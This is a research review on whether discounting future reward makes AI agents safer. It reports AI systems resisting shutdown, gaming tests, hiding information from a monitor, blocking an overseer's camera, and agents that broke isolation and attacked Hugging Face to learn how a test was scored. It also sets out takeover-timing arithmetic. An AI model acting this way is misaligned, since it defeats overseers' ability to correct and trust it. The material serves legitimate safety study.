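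These results are about randomly chosen goals, but training does not choose goals at random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider an agent that has learned a goal that fits its training and can either shut down or carry on in a situation unlike any it has met before. Suppose its goal makes shutting down the best choice. Swapping the reward for shutting down with the reward of a new state that the agent could visit repeatedly produces another goal that fits the training equally well, because neither state occurred there. With this goal, the agent would rather carry on, since it can collect the higher reward again and again. If there are n such states, at least n goals favour avoiding shutdown for each goal that favours accepting it. If training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits, the agent avoids shutdown with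 probability at least n/(n + 1).

The swap works only if the agent is patient enough for the repeated visits to count for more than a single one. Suppose it can reach a state d steps later than it could have shut down, and can then remain there. The swap then requires γᵈ > 1 − γ. This holds for d up to 458 at γ = 0.99 and up to 21 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.5, it holds only for states that the agent can reach as quickly as it can shut down. A lower discount factor therefore reduces n and weakens the guarantee that the agent will resist, but it does not guarantee that the agent will comply.

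Both theorems describe how many goals would produce these motives, but not how strongly the agent would act on them. An agent with γ = 0.5 might avoid shutdown under nearly as many goals as one with γ = 0.99, yet give up almost nothing to do so. For a designer who relies on discounting, how much the agent would give up matters more than the number of goals.

### Would agents have the motive at all?

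Thorstad, a philosopher, doubts that the theorems show much about how real agents would behave. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he replaces the shutdown state in Turner and colleagues' model with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does something harmless, such as count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it offers more options than anywhere else, so most reward functions favour entering it at any discount factor. Designers could therefore make agents safe just by offering them a Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would see that all those states are effectively the same, then counting states is also a poor way to predict whether an agent will accept shutdown.

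Thorstad also rejects Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that all goals consistent with training are equally likely. He argues that modern AI systems, like people, learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases. A person who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes does not need a separate lesson about stealing albino snakes. Similarly, an agent that has learned to honour requests to stop would probably honour an unfamiliar request.

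His reply to Thornley starts from the example of a dog that wants to eat something it found on a walk but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running when nobody objects, but still shut down on request. The request is evidence that continuing may cause harm, and the agent may also care about doing what people ask. This reply works best against the theorem that ignores costs, which assumes that the agent does not mind having tampered with its button. The Third Theorem shows, without that assumption, that a patient agent would give up early utility for later utility, whatever utility measures. But if defying a request lowers the agent's utility enough, resisting shutdown will never be worthwhile.

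*Revisiting the shutdown problem* dates from June 2026. The next month, in the attack on Hugging Face described below, AI agents recognised that what they were doing was outside their assigned task, and did it anyway. The attack was not an existential catastrophe, which is what Thorstad's argument concerns, so it does not refute him. But it weakens the inference that an agent that knows what people want will do it. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad had complained that the theorems describe agents wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to see why they shouldn't. The agents in July showed a somewhat similar combination of skill and poor judgement.

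Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that even a benevolent agent may have a motive to seize power or resist shutdown. If an agent treats its goal as settled and sees no value in correction, people's power to override it can only reduce its chances of success. It therefore has a reason to weaken that power wherever the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. An agent that values human welfare could do this without hurting anyone, by making itself indispensable or influencing the people who can override it. Clark's argument doesn't apply to an agent that is unsure of its goal or expects its overseers to catch its mistakes.

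Quiet methods of this kind are a problem for discounting, which deters an agent only to the extent that it has to give up reward or wait for it. An agent may make itself indispensable simply by working well, earning its usual reward throughout.

### A hundred half-lives

A rough estimate from an online forum suggests that discounting could deter an agent even from seizing the whole planet. The estimate takes the Earth's mass, about 6 × 10²⁷ grams, and multiplies it by a few hundred to account for the advantage of working undisturbed. This makes a takeover worth about 10³⁰ times what the agent would otherwise produce. Since 10³⁰ is about 2¹⁰⁰, the takeover is not worth pursuing if its payoff is more than 100 half-lives away, which is 100 seconds for an agent with a half-life of one second.

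The arithmetic is correct, and the result changes little with the size of the prize. A prize a thousand times larger would justify waiting only about ten more half-lives. The weak points are the assumptions about how long the prize takes to obtain and what the agent gives up to get it.

A half-life of one second would make the agent nearly useless. A reward one minute away would have a weight of about 10⁻¹⁸, so the agent would not prepare for anything a minute ahead. A half-life of one day would allow much more useful work, but it would deter only takeovers that need more than 100 days. More capable agents would need less time to take over. If the fastest possible takeover shortens from six months to a week, the longest safe half-life falls from about 44 hours to 1.7 hours. Designers would therefore have to make the agent more short-sighted as it became able to handle longer projects.

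The estimate also treats the length of a takeover as known. Suppose the agent expects a takeover to need 200 half-lives but sees a one-in-a-billion chance of finishing within 60. The expected value of that chance is still more than 800 times the ordinary reward, so the agent attempts the takeover.

The amount of ordinary reward the agent gives up matters in a similar way. If it gives up only a millionth of that reward, it will wait 20 half-lives longer than if it gave up all of it. If it gives up nothing, no delay deters it under any discounting scheme.

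A takeover that benefits the agent at every stage is even harder to deter by discounting, because the agent doesn't need to value the final result. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 can give up 10% of its reward at any step to acquire resources that raise all its later rewards by 2%. The discounted sum of those later rewards is nine times the present one, so a 2% increase is worth 18% of a step's reward, more than the 10% it gives up. The same calculation holds at every later step, so the agent keeps expanding. After 350 steps it has about a thousand times its original resources, even though it initially gave rewards that far away a weight of only about 10⁻¹⁶. If expanding meant giving up a step's entire reward, the agent would do it only if its later rewards rose by more than 11%.

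Heavier discounting may affect what kind of power an agent seeks more than whether it seeks power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that optimal agents might tend to gather short-term power when their discount factor is low and long-term power when it is high. Whether short-term power is safer depends on how easily it leads to more power.

A cap on reward per step rules out the reward of 10³⁰, and an agent needs such a cap anyway to protect against Pascal's mugging. An agent that already earns half the maximum can at most double its reward. It may still want to avoid shutdown, but reward losses and delays as large as those in Saklakov's model can then be enough to deter it.

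### Harm in pursuit of a near goal

Takeover is a long-term plan, but an agent can also resist shutdown to get something it wants within minutes. Thorstad reviews an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% or less for the OpenAI models, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind explained to three models exactly how to shut themselves down, the resistance disappeared, which suggests that much of it came from unclear instructions. Either way, the models could gain only a few more answers by resisting, and a discount half-life of a day or even an hour would barely have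 reduced the value of those answers.

A far more serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive appears to have been to learn how the test was scored. A mistake in the test had made some tasks impossible, and the agents were looking for a way to pass anyway.

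Nothing in this account requires a long horizon. The agents began to communicate on 8 July and started the attack on 11 July. With a half-life of one day, a reward three days away still has an eighth of its weight. A half-life of a few hours would have reduced it much further, but it would have reduced the reward for honest work by the same amount, because the reward comes at the end of the test whether the agent solves the task or cheats. Discounting favours honest work only when cheating takes longer. Such an agent would also have given little weight to the damage to Hugging Face, because discounting reduces the weight of later harms too.

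Some of the agents' behaviour is hard to explain if each was pursuing only its own score. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary with the same title that some agents risked failing their own tasks to test an idea, and that others agreed to end their runs early so that the rest could learn about the scoring. An agent that cared only about its own reward would have had no reason to make that sacrifice, whatever its discount factor. If agents can come to value a group's success, shortening the horizon of each agent's own reward may not shorten the horizon of the group's goals, because other agents can continue a project after one agent's run ends.

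## What happens to harms that arrive late?

Discounting reduces penalties in the same way as rewards. At γ = 0.99, a harm 1,000 steps away has a weight of 0.00004, so its penalty must be about 23,000 times larger than that for an immediate harm to deter the agent equally. In general, an agent accepts a benefit B now in exchange for an unavoidable penalty C after d steps whenever B is greater than γᵈC (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026, *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*). An agent with γ = 0.99 will therefore cause 20,000 units of damage 1,000 steps from now to gain one unit immediately.

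The damage counts for more as it gets closer. When it is 100 steps away, the same 20,000 units count for about 7,300, and the agent would give up that much reward to prevent them. If it will still be able to prevent the damage at that point by giving up little reward, it plans from the start to do so, because exponential discounting keeps its preferences consistent over time. Late harms are most dangerous when the agent cannot reverse the decision that causes them.

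As with rewards, a harm with an uncertain delay counts for more than one with a known delay of the same average length. Damage equally likely to arrive after 100 or 1,900 steps has about 4,200 times the weight of damage certain to arrive after 1,000 steps. A discounting agent most neglects harms that it knows will be slow, such as the gradual build-up of a pollutant.

### How large must the penalty be?

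In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) describe a car moving too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian. The collision has not happened yet, but no action can prevent it. They call such a state irrecoverable and assume that failure follows within H steps. After a failure, the agent receives a penalty of C at every step forever.

The best that an agent can hope for in an irrecoverable state is the maximum reward for H steps, followed by the penalty. The worst it can get by staying safe is the minimum reward forever. Staying safe is therefore always better if

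C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards per step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, C must exceed 1/γᴴ − 1:

| Longest delay before failure | Penalty needed at γ = 0.9 | At γ = 0.99 | At γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 1.9 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 100 steps | about 38,000 | 1.7 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 steps | about 6 × 10⁴⁵ | about 23,000 | 1.7 |

Thomas and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots that had to move forward without falling over, using γ = 0.99 and predictions ten steps ahead. A small penalty is enough over such short delays, and the robots earned competitive rewards and had fewer safety violations than robots trained with several other methods.

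Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove more generally in *Safe Value Functions* that if there is a limit T on how long an unavoidable failure can take to arrive, any penalty at or above some finite threshold makes every optimal policy safe without making the agent worse at its task. But the penalty needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/γᵀ, so it can be enormous for a short-sighted agent. Massiani and colleagues add that an oversized penalty can interfere with learning in practice.

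Both proofs concern deterministic environments. Where accidents happen by chance, a very large penalty also makes the agent give up work to avoid small immediate risks. Suppose designers set a one-off penalty of 23,000 so that a harm 1,000 steps away still counts for about 1 after discounting. A 1 in 10,000 chance of the same harm at the next step then counts for 2.3, so an agent that earns one unit per step would give up two steps of work to avoid it. The large penalty also makes the agent more vulnerable to Pascal's mugging, because a threat to cause the harm carries so much weight.

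Penalties work badly when designers will accept a small risk of failure but not a large one. In an example from Massiani and colleagues, an agent with a discount factor of 0.1 can stay safe and earn nothing, or earn 1 and fail one step later. The designers allow it to choose failure 10% of the time. The agent always chooses failure if the penalty is below 10 and never does if it is above 10. At exactly 10 it is indifferent, so no penalty reliably produces the 10% rate.

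Meinert and colleagues recommend an explicit safety constraint for any outcome the agent should avoid no matter when it would occur. Maximising the long-run average reward would not help, because no single finite harm changes that average.

### Discounting inside side-effect penalties

Since designers cannot list every possible harm, some researchers have tried to penalise side effects in general. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) measures how much an agent's actions reduce its ability to reach other states. If a state is N steps away, its reachability is γᵣᴺ, where γᵣ is a discount factor used only for this purpose. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with a baseline in which the agent does nothing.

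Only permanent losses count when γᵣ = 1, but delays also count when γᵣ = 0.99. For example, an action that moves a state from 10 steps away to 20 then lowers its reachability from 0.90 to 0.82. However, discounting makes remote options nearly worthless. Permanently cutting off a state 1,000 steps away reduces its reachability by only 0.00004, compared with 1 if γᵣ = 1.

The baseline also matters, because an agent may undo its own good work if the baseline is a world in which it never acted. In one test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. With γᵣ = 0.99, it took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back, because the vase breaks in the baseline. With γᵣ = 1 and a penalty only for losses, it left the vase off the belt, since taking it off was reversible and incurred no penalty.

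Krakovna and colleagues remove this incentive by comparing the world with one in which the agent skipped only its latest action. This comparison misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step, and when it later breaks, it breaks in the comparison world too. To capture such effects, they compare two imagined futures in which the agent does nothing further, one with the latest action and one without it. They weight the difference k steps ahead by (1 − γ)γᵏ, using the agent's own discount factor. The loss of a vase that breaks after k steps then counts for about γᵏ, which is again 0.00004 when γ = 0.99 and k = 1,000.

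The method also fails to penalize any harm that would have happened if the agent had done nothing. If an agent driving on a winding road did nothing, the car would crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, the method compares the discounted reward the agent could earn after taking an action with what it could earn after doing nothing for one step. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences, scaled to the agent's situation. It counts gains as well as losses because an agent that becomes more able to pursue its goals may also become harder to correct.

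Here the discount factor, γ, is used to compute the auxiliary values. Turner and colleagues set it to 0.996 by default, which gives an effective horizon of 250 steps. At low values of γ, the auxiliary rewards depended so much on the agent's immediate surroundings that ordinary movement incurred a large penalty. As γ approached 1, the auxiliary values became harder to learn.

The method can miss a delayed effect even when γ is high. Suppose the agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal is to stay on. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch at the first step is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the second. The penalty is the difference between these values, which is only 1 even though disabling the switch determines whether the agent stays on. In tests,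 the version that used this one-step comparison disabled the switch.

A second version has the agent either act or do nothing, then stay inactive until step 9, and compares the two outcomes at that step. This captures the shutdown, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that a comparison at a single later step misses effects that appear after that step. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to language-model agents by replacing the discounted values with scores from any set of overseers, so a late harm counts only if an overseer foresees it.

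### Discounting harm more slowly than reward

The natural fix is to discount harm more slowly than reward, for example with a factor of 0.999 per step for harm and 0.99 for reward. A harm 1,000 steps away would then have a weight of 0.37, compared with 0.00004 for a reward at the same distance.

If these weights depend on delay, the agent's preferences become inconsistent over time. Suppose that at step 500 it can earn 10 units of reward by causing 1 unit of harm. At the start, the reward counts for 0.07 and the harm for 0.61, so the agent plans to refrain. At step 500, the reward counts for 10 and the harm for 1, so it goes ahead. It starts to prefer going ahead when the opportunity is about 254 steps away. To stay consistent, all the weights would have to change by the same factor, but each passing step raises the weight of every remaining reward by about 1% and the weight of every remaining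 harm by only 0.1%.

Tying the weights to dates restores consistency, but it makes harm count more and more relative to reward. By step 500, a unit of harm weighs about 92 times as much as a unit of reward on the same date, and by step 1,000 about 8,500 times as much. Since this ratio grows without limit, the agent eventually refuses any risk. If each step of work earns one unit of reward and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one unit of harm, the agent stops working after about 1,018 steps.

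Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Mixed Criteria*, review decision problems whose objective is the total of several discounted sums, each with its own discount factor. They show that including the date in the description of the agent's situation turns such a problem into an ordinary one with a single discount factor. Their earlier paper, *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria*, shows that in some problems, even with finitely many situations and actions, every policy that ignores the date falls short of the best by more than some fixed amount. A best policy always exists when situations and actions are finite in number, and it stops depending on the date after some point. If harm has the higher discount factor, the policy from then on minimises harm and uses reward only to break ties.

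Designers could instead limit total discounted harm and let the agent maximise reward within that limit. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* finds that the best policy in this case may choose at random in a few early situations before its choices become fixed. But the agent may use up its harm allowance early. Suppose it can earn one extra unit of reward at any step by causing one unit of harm, and the limit on total harm, discounted at 0.999 per step, is 100. Its best policy is to cause harm at each of the first 105 steps, cause it with some probability at the next, and cause none after that, because early rewards count the most.

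A different problem arises if harm is measured by its long-run average while reward is still discounted. *A Weighted Markov Decision Process* studies this combination, and Feinberg and Shwartz note that it may have no best policy. In the same example, the long-run average harm is zero if the agent ever stops, so it always gains by continuing for one more step. If it never stops, the average rises to 1, and a heavy enough penalty on the average makes never stopping the worst choice.

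Vetoing unsafe actions avoids both the inconsistency and the growing ratio. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a separate value function for safety, with its own discount factor. Each safe step scores 1, and a failure scores −1/(1 − γ), which is −100 at γ = 0.99. The resulting value gives a lower limit on the expected time to failure, which is 138 steps for a value of 50 and 527 steps for a value of 99. If designers block every action whose safety value is below a fixed threshold, the same actions are blocked on every date, so an agent that discounts reward exponentially still plans consistently. But a failure that is certain to come after 1,000 steps has a safety value of 99.99, and perfect safety has a value of 100. The safety discount factor therefore has to be high enough that the slowest harm that matters lowers the safety value noticeably.

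Designers could also penalize the agent when it acts, rather than when the resulting harm arrives. Side-effect penalties already work this way, and the discount factor used to forecast the harm does not have to match the agent's own. With a forecasting factor of 0.999, the agent would immediately receive 37% of the full penalty for a vase that will break in 1,000 steps, even if its own γ were 0.9. Its plans would stay consistent, because a single discount factor would apply to all its rewards and penalties. However, this requires a reliable forecast of each action's effects. And if the penalty covers only losses, an agent that has already been penalized for some damage gains nothing by preventing it later.

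### Can a shorter horizon make an agent more dangerous?

Some people argue that shortening an agent's horizon makes outcomes worse before it makes them better. If the agent is aligned, meaning that it wants what people want, it does the most good with a long horizon. As its horizon shrinks, it starts to use up resources for quick gains. Discounting makes the agent safer only when the horizon is too short for it to do serious damage.

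Suppose an agent manages a forest. It can harvest 2 units of timber at every step forever, or fell the whole forest for 100 units and get nothing afterward. Felling requires some steps of preparation, during which the agent harvests nothing.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon (steps) | Value of keeping the forest | Value of felling it after 10 steps | Value of felling it after 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
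| 0.99 | 100 | 200 | 90 | 99 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 95 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 90 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 2.8 | 70 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 2.02 | about 0 | 1 |

If preparation takes 10 steps, the agent destroys the forest when its effective horizon is between about 5 and 38 steps. An agent with a longer horizon values the later harvests enough to keep the forest, and one with a shorter horizon isn't willing to prepare.

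The turning point depends on what the agent can do. If it can prepare in a single step, it fells the forest at any effective horizon between 1.02 and 49 steps, so shortening the horizon protects the forest only if the agent gives almost no weight to anything after the current step. A very capable AI might do great damage within hours, and a horizon that is safe for one agent could be in the destructive range for its successor.

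The argument against discounting is strongest for an agent that is already aligned, since discounting can only make its goals worse. If an agent's goals are wrong, a long horizon may lead it to seize power, and shortening the horizon can help from the start. Designers who don't know whether an agent is aligned therefore have to weigh the schemes discounting might prevent against the slow damage it might encourage.

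In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) find a similar pattern when they vary an agent's capability instead of its horizon. They study agents with a fixed objective that only approximates what people want. Under their assumptions, random behaviour is harmless, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe, and an agent with suitably limited capability can do better than either.

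Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. Outages fall immediately, but a serious blackout may come much later. A lower discount factor would make this plan more attractive, because the blackout would count for less. Marklund and colleagues instead limit how far the agent can depart from harmless behaviour, which makes it less likely to adopt such a plan.

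## Can training give an AI agent a chosen time preference?

The calculations so far assume that an agent weights rewards exactly according to its discount factor, γ. A designer can guarantee this for a planning program that uses γ in its calculations. For language models and other trained neural networks, γ is a setting of the training algorithm. It affects how training changes the network, but the finished network may have a different time preference, or no consistent one.

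### Rewards at the end of a run

Sometimes the training discount has no effect on which behaviour is best. In *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) consider training episodes that last exactly H steps and give a single reward at the end, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The expected discounted return is γᴴ times the probability of success. Since γᴴ is the same for every strategy, for any γ above 0 the strategy most likely to succeed also has the highest discounted return.

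Suppose an agent has 500 steps to complete a task that graders check at the end. Honest work passes 60% of the time, and tampering with the check passes 80% of the time. Without discounting, the expected returns are 0.6 and 0.8. At γ = 0.99 they fall to 0.0039 and 0.0053, so tampering is still better. A low γ gives this agent no reason to avoid slow schemes that succeed by the end of the episode.

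If an episode ends as soon as the agent succeeds or fails, discounting rewards early success, because success at step T earns γᵀ. Suppose a careful method succeeds 90% of the time at step 200, and a hasty one succeeds 60% of the time at step 100. At γ = 0.99 the hasty method is worth more (0.22 versus 0.12), but at γ = 0.999 the careful one is (0.74 versus 0.54). Adalat and colleagues show that in episodes of up to H steps, γ must be at least (1 − ξ)^(1/H) to keep the discounted return within ξ of the true probability of success. For episodes of up to 1,000 steps and an error of at most 0.05, that is about 0.99995. Designers who care only about success can set γ to 1, because the return is still finite when episodes end.

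### Discounting as a training aid

Researchers who train agents usually choose the discount factor γ to make learning work. *AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms typically fix it at 0.99 or 0.995. A γ below 1 makes the agent's estimates less noisy but biases them.

The best compromise can differ from one situation to another, so Wang and colleagues train a small extra network to set γ between 0.9 and 0.999 for each situation. Rewarding this network for accurate predictions can push γ too low, because a low γ makes the target easier to predict by removing much of the uncertain future from it. In one version of this approach, γ fell to an average of 0.9000, the lowest value allowed, in all three test environments. Wang and colleagues instead trained the network to match rewards over several steps. With one learning algorithm,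 a simulated humanoid robot then scored about 6,900, compared with 5,400 at a fixed γ.

Language-model training usually leaves out discounting. A step is often a single token, which is a word or part of a word, and the reward often comes only when the answer is complete. At γ = 0.99, the first token of a 1,000-token answer would get about 0.00004 of the credit. Discounting would also favour short answers, for the same reason that it favours the hasty method above. OpenAI applied no discount when it trained InstructGPT, an early assistant model, in 2022. DeepSeek introduced a popular method called group relative policy optimisation in 2024, which in its basic form gives every token in an answer equal credit for the final score. Leading labs seldom publish the discount they use for their newest models, but a γ of 1 is the normal starting point.

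### Why an agent may not inherit its training discount

Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety* that an agent trained to earn a reward often does not adopt that reward as its goal, especially when it is used in conditions unlike its training. He would like a theory that predicts an agent's goals from how developers trained it, but no such theory exists yet.

The problem is particularly hard for time preference. Imagine one agent that cares only about its current task, and another that wants influence over the next decade and does its tasks well so that its developers will deploy it. If both complete every task equally well, they earn the same reward in training. Changing γ makes no difference, and even setting γ = 0 can't separate them if they take the same actions at every step. Training discourages the second agent's long-term goal only when that goal lowers its reward.

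Some researchers expect short-term goals to be more likely anyway, because developers train agents on tasks that last a week at most and so never directly reward a plan that takes a year. This is a reasonable argument about reinforcement learning, but language models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing. That writing includes many descriptions of people saving for retirement, planning careers and giving in to temptation, so a model may acquire habits of choosing between now and later before reinforcement learning begins.

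### What language models choose

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured how language models discount delayed money by asking them to choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that sum was $2,000, for example, money at that delay had a weight of one half.

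The discount weights for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, closely followed a hyperbolic curve, and an exponential curve fitted them poorly. In more capable models, as measured by a test of general knowledge, the hyperbolic fit was better and the exponential fit was worse. But Mazeika and colleagues left out models whose answers did not produce a consistent curve, so the trend applies only to models with a measurable time preference.

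The shape of the discount curve matters most at long delays. Suppose a hyperbolic and an exponential agent both give half weight to money a year away. At ten years, the exponential agent gives it a weight of 0.1% and the hyperbolic agent 9%. Mazeika and colleagues' conclusion that the larger models place considerable weight on future value does not follow from the shape alone, because a hyperbolic curve can also be steep. If a hyperbolic agent gives money t months away a weight of 1/(1 + t), money five years away gets only 1.6%, compared with 55% for an exponential agent with γ = 0.99 per month.

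Hyperbolic discounting can lead an agent to reverse its plans or, if it can edit itself, to freeze its discount weights. Researchers can't tell whether a model would do either by asking it questions at only one point in time.

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a standard 27-question survey that psychologists use with people. They fitted the answers with a formula that gives a payment delayed by t days a weight of 1/(1 + kt). Human participants had a k of about 0.013, so a payment lost half its weight after about 77 days. The models had a k below 0.005, 3 to 8 times lower, so a payment took more than 200 days to lose half its weight. The results depended on whether the models reasoned step by step, which made a model with 4 billion parameters favour immediate money more strongly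 but made one with 8 billion more patient.

Another test in the same work checked whether models could take a deadline into account. Its 960 prompts offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. In some prompts the money had to arrive within one to five years, so only the $20,000 would come in time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the small model that Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied most closely, chose the ten-year option about half the time. Its choices depended mostly on the order in which the options appeared, and the size of the larger sum had almost no effect.

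Of 29 other models given the same test, only frontier models, including Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, chose correctly 95% to 100% of the time. The smaller Claude models reached that level with a simple either-or rule that stopped working at longer deadlines. Failure on this test is therefore mainly a weakness of less capable models. The test also measures how well a model applies someone else's deadline, which is different from the model's own time preference.

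Answers to questions about money are a poor guide to an agent's own goals. A language model has no use for $1,000, and its answer may reflect what it has read about interest rates, inflation or typical human choices. Even a perfectly patient investor would prefer $1,000 now to $1,010 in five years. Mazeika and colleagues found some connection between models' pairwise choices and their answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time, but these questions were also hypothetical.

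A better test would give an agent a real task in which it can sacrifice reward now for an advantage in a later episode. If it does, its objective extends beyond the current episode, regardless of how it answers questions about money.

### Changing the preference directly

Designers could also try to train a time preference by example. In a test on political preferences, Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give the answers that a simulated citizens' assembly would give. Its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, including on questions it had not seen in training. The same method could teach a model to answer as if it had a γ of 0.99 per day, but its answers alone would not show that its plans followed the same curve. The assembly experiment gives some reason to doubt that they would, because after training the model named its highest-ranked option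 in only 30.0% of open-ended questions, down from 36.6%.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues used a method called activation steering to change a model's time preference without retraining it. As a language model processes text, it passes long lists of numbers, called activations, through a series of layers. The researchers found a direction in the activations that distinguished short-term from long-term answers, and pushed the activations along it while the model ran. At the best setting, this multiplied the small Qwen model's odds of choosing a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. Pushing the other way made its answers more short-term. In longer pieces of writing, steering shifted the emphasis between immediate priorities and strategy.

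The method is still crude, and a slightly stronger push made the model's writing worse. The researchers could read the preference most accurately at layer 26, where it predicted the model's choice 99.2% of the time, but steering worked best four to seven layers earlier, so detecting a preference does not show where best to change it. The experiments covered one small model and mostly financial choices, and did not test agents working through a task.

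Steering also moves an agent's choices in a general direction, whereas a discount factor specifies an exact trade-off at every delay. The safety calculations depend on how much reward the agent would give up to gain something in 100 days, and a designer can't work that out from a 3.4-fold increase in the odds of a patient answer.

### Optimising one step at a time

Instead of controlling the final preference, designers can restrict what training rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method whose full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through a sequence of actions that its designers would not want. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training strengthens an action if it leads to high reward later in the episode:

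objective = reward now + expected discounted reward later

MONA replaces the second term with an overseer's judgement:

objective = reward now + approval now

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The training objective sets γ to 0, so later outcomes do not reinforce the action. The agent can still learn to make long-term plans, but only ones whose steps look useful to the overseer.

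This puts into practice the theorem that a suitable reward can make the same policy best at any γ. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval correctly measures the long-term value of each action, a one-step agent does as well as an agent that optimises over the whole episode. If the approval instead measures how well an expert would do after each action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. The hoped-for safety benefit is that the overseer supplies the foresight, so the agent gains nothing from preparing a trick that will raise its reward at a later step, unless the overseer mistakes the preparation for useful work.

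Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It received a small reward for valid, correct tests and a larger one if the program passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write very easy tests and then pass them with poor code. Its measured reward was high, but the code did badly on tests the model had not written. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better.

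In the second setting, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approve or reject the loan using only the rewritten text. In the synthetic data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the information in its tone, which the monitor did not detect. It described an applicant's finances more critically when the application listed her as English than when it listed her as Welsh, then used the tone to decide. With MONA, the model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the stated nationality did not affect its performance.

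The third setting was a small grid on which an agent could push boxes into a hole. A camera ended the episode after the first box, but an agent that blocked the camera could push in a second box and earn double. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the released results for a neural network trained on this task, and adds runs in which other models learned to supply the approval:

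| Training method | Blocked the camera and cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The exact approval came from a policy that already did the task correctly, which designers of a real system would not have. With learned approval, the agent did not cheat but rarely did anything useful either. This may be partly because Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Still, the result shows that an overseer is not necessarily good just because the agent does not cheat.

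### What one-step training costs

MONA makes an agent less likely to learn strategies that work for reasons the overseer can't foresee. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake but that turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance, so a MONA agent would have been unlikely to learn it. In Go, this would only make the agent play worse, because the rules define winning exactly. But where the reward is flawed, a strategy that nobody understands may be a way of exploiting the flaw.

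Basing approval on actual results would recover these strategies but also bring back the problem. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan experiment by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision and using the result as approval. The model again learned to hide nationality in its tone, because the copy responded to it. Approval is safest when the overseer asks whether an action would help them finish the task themselves, but this also limits the agent most. If the overseer instead waits for the real outcome and rewards the agent based on it, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

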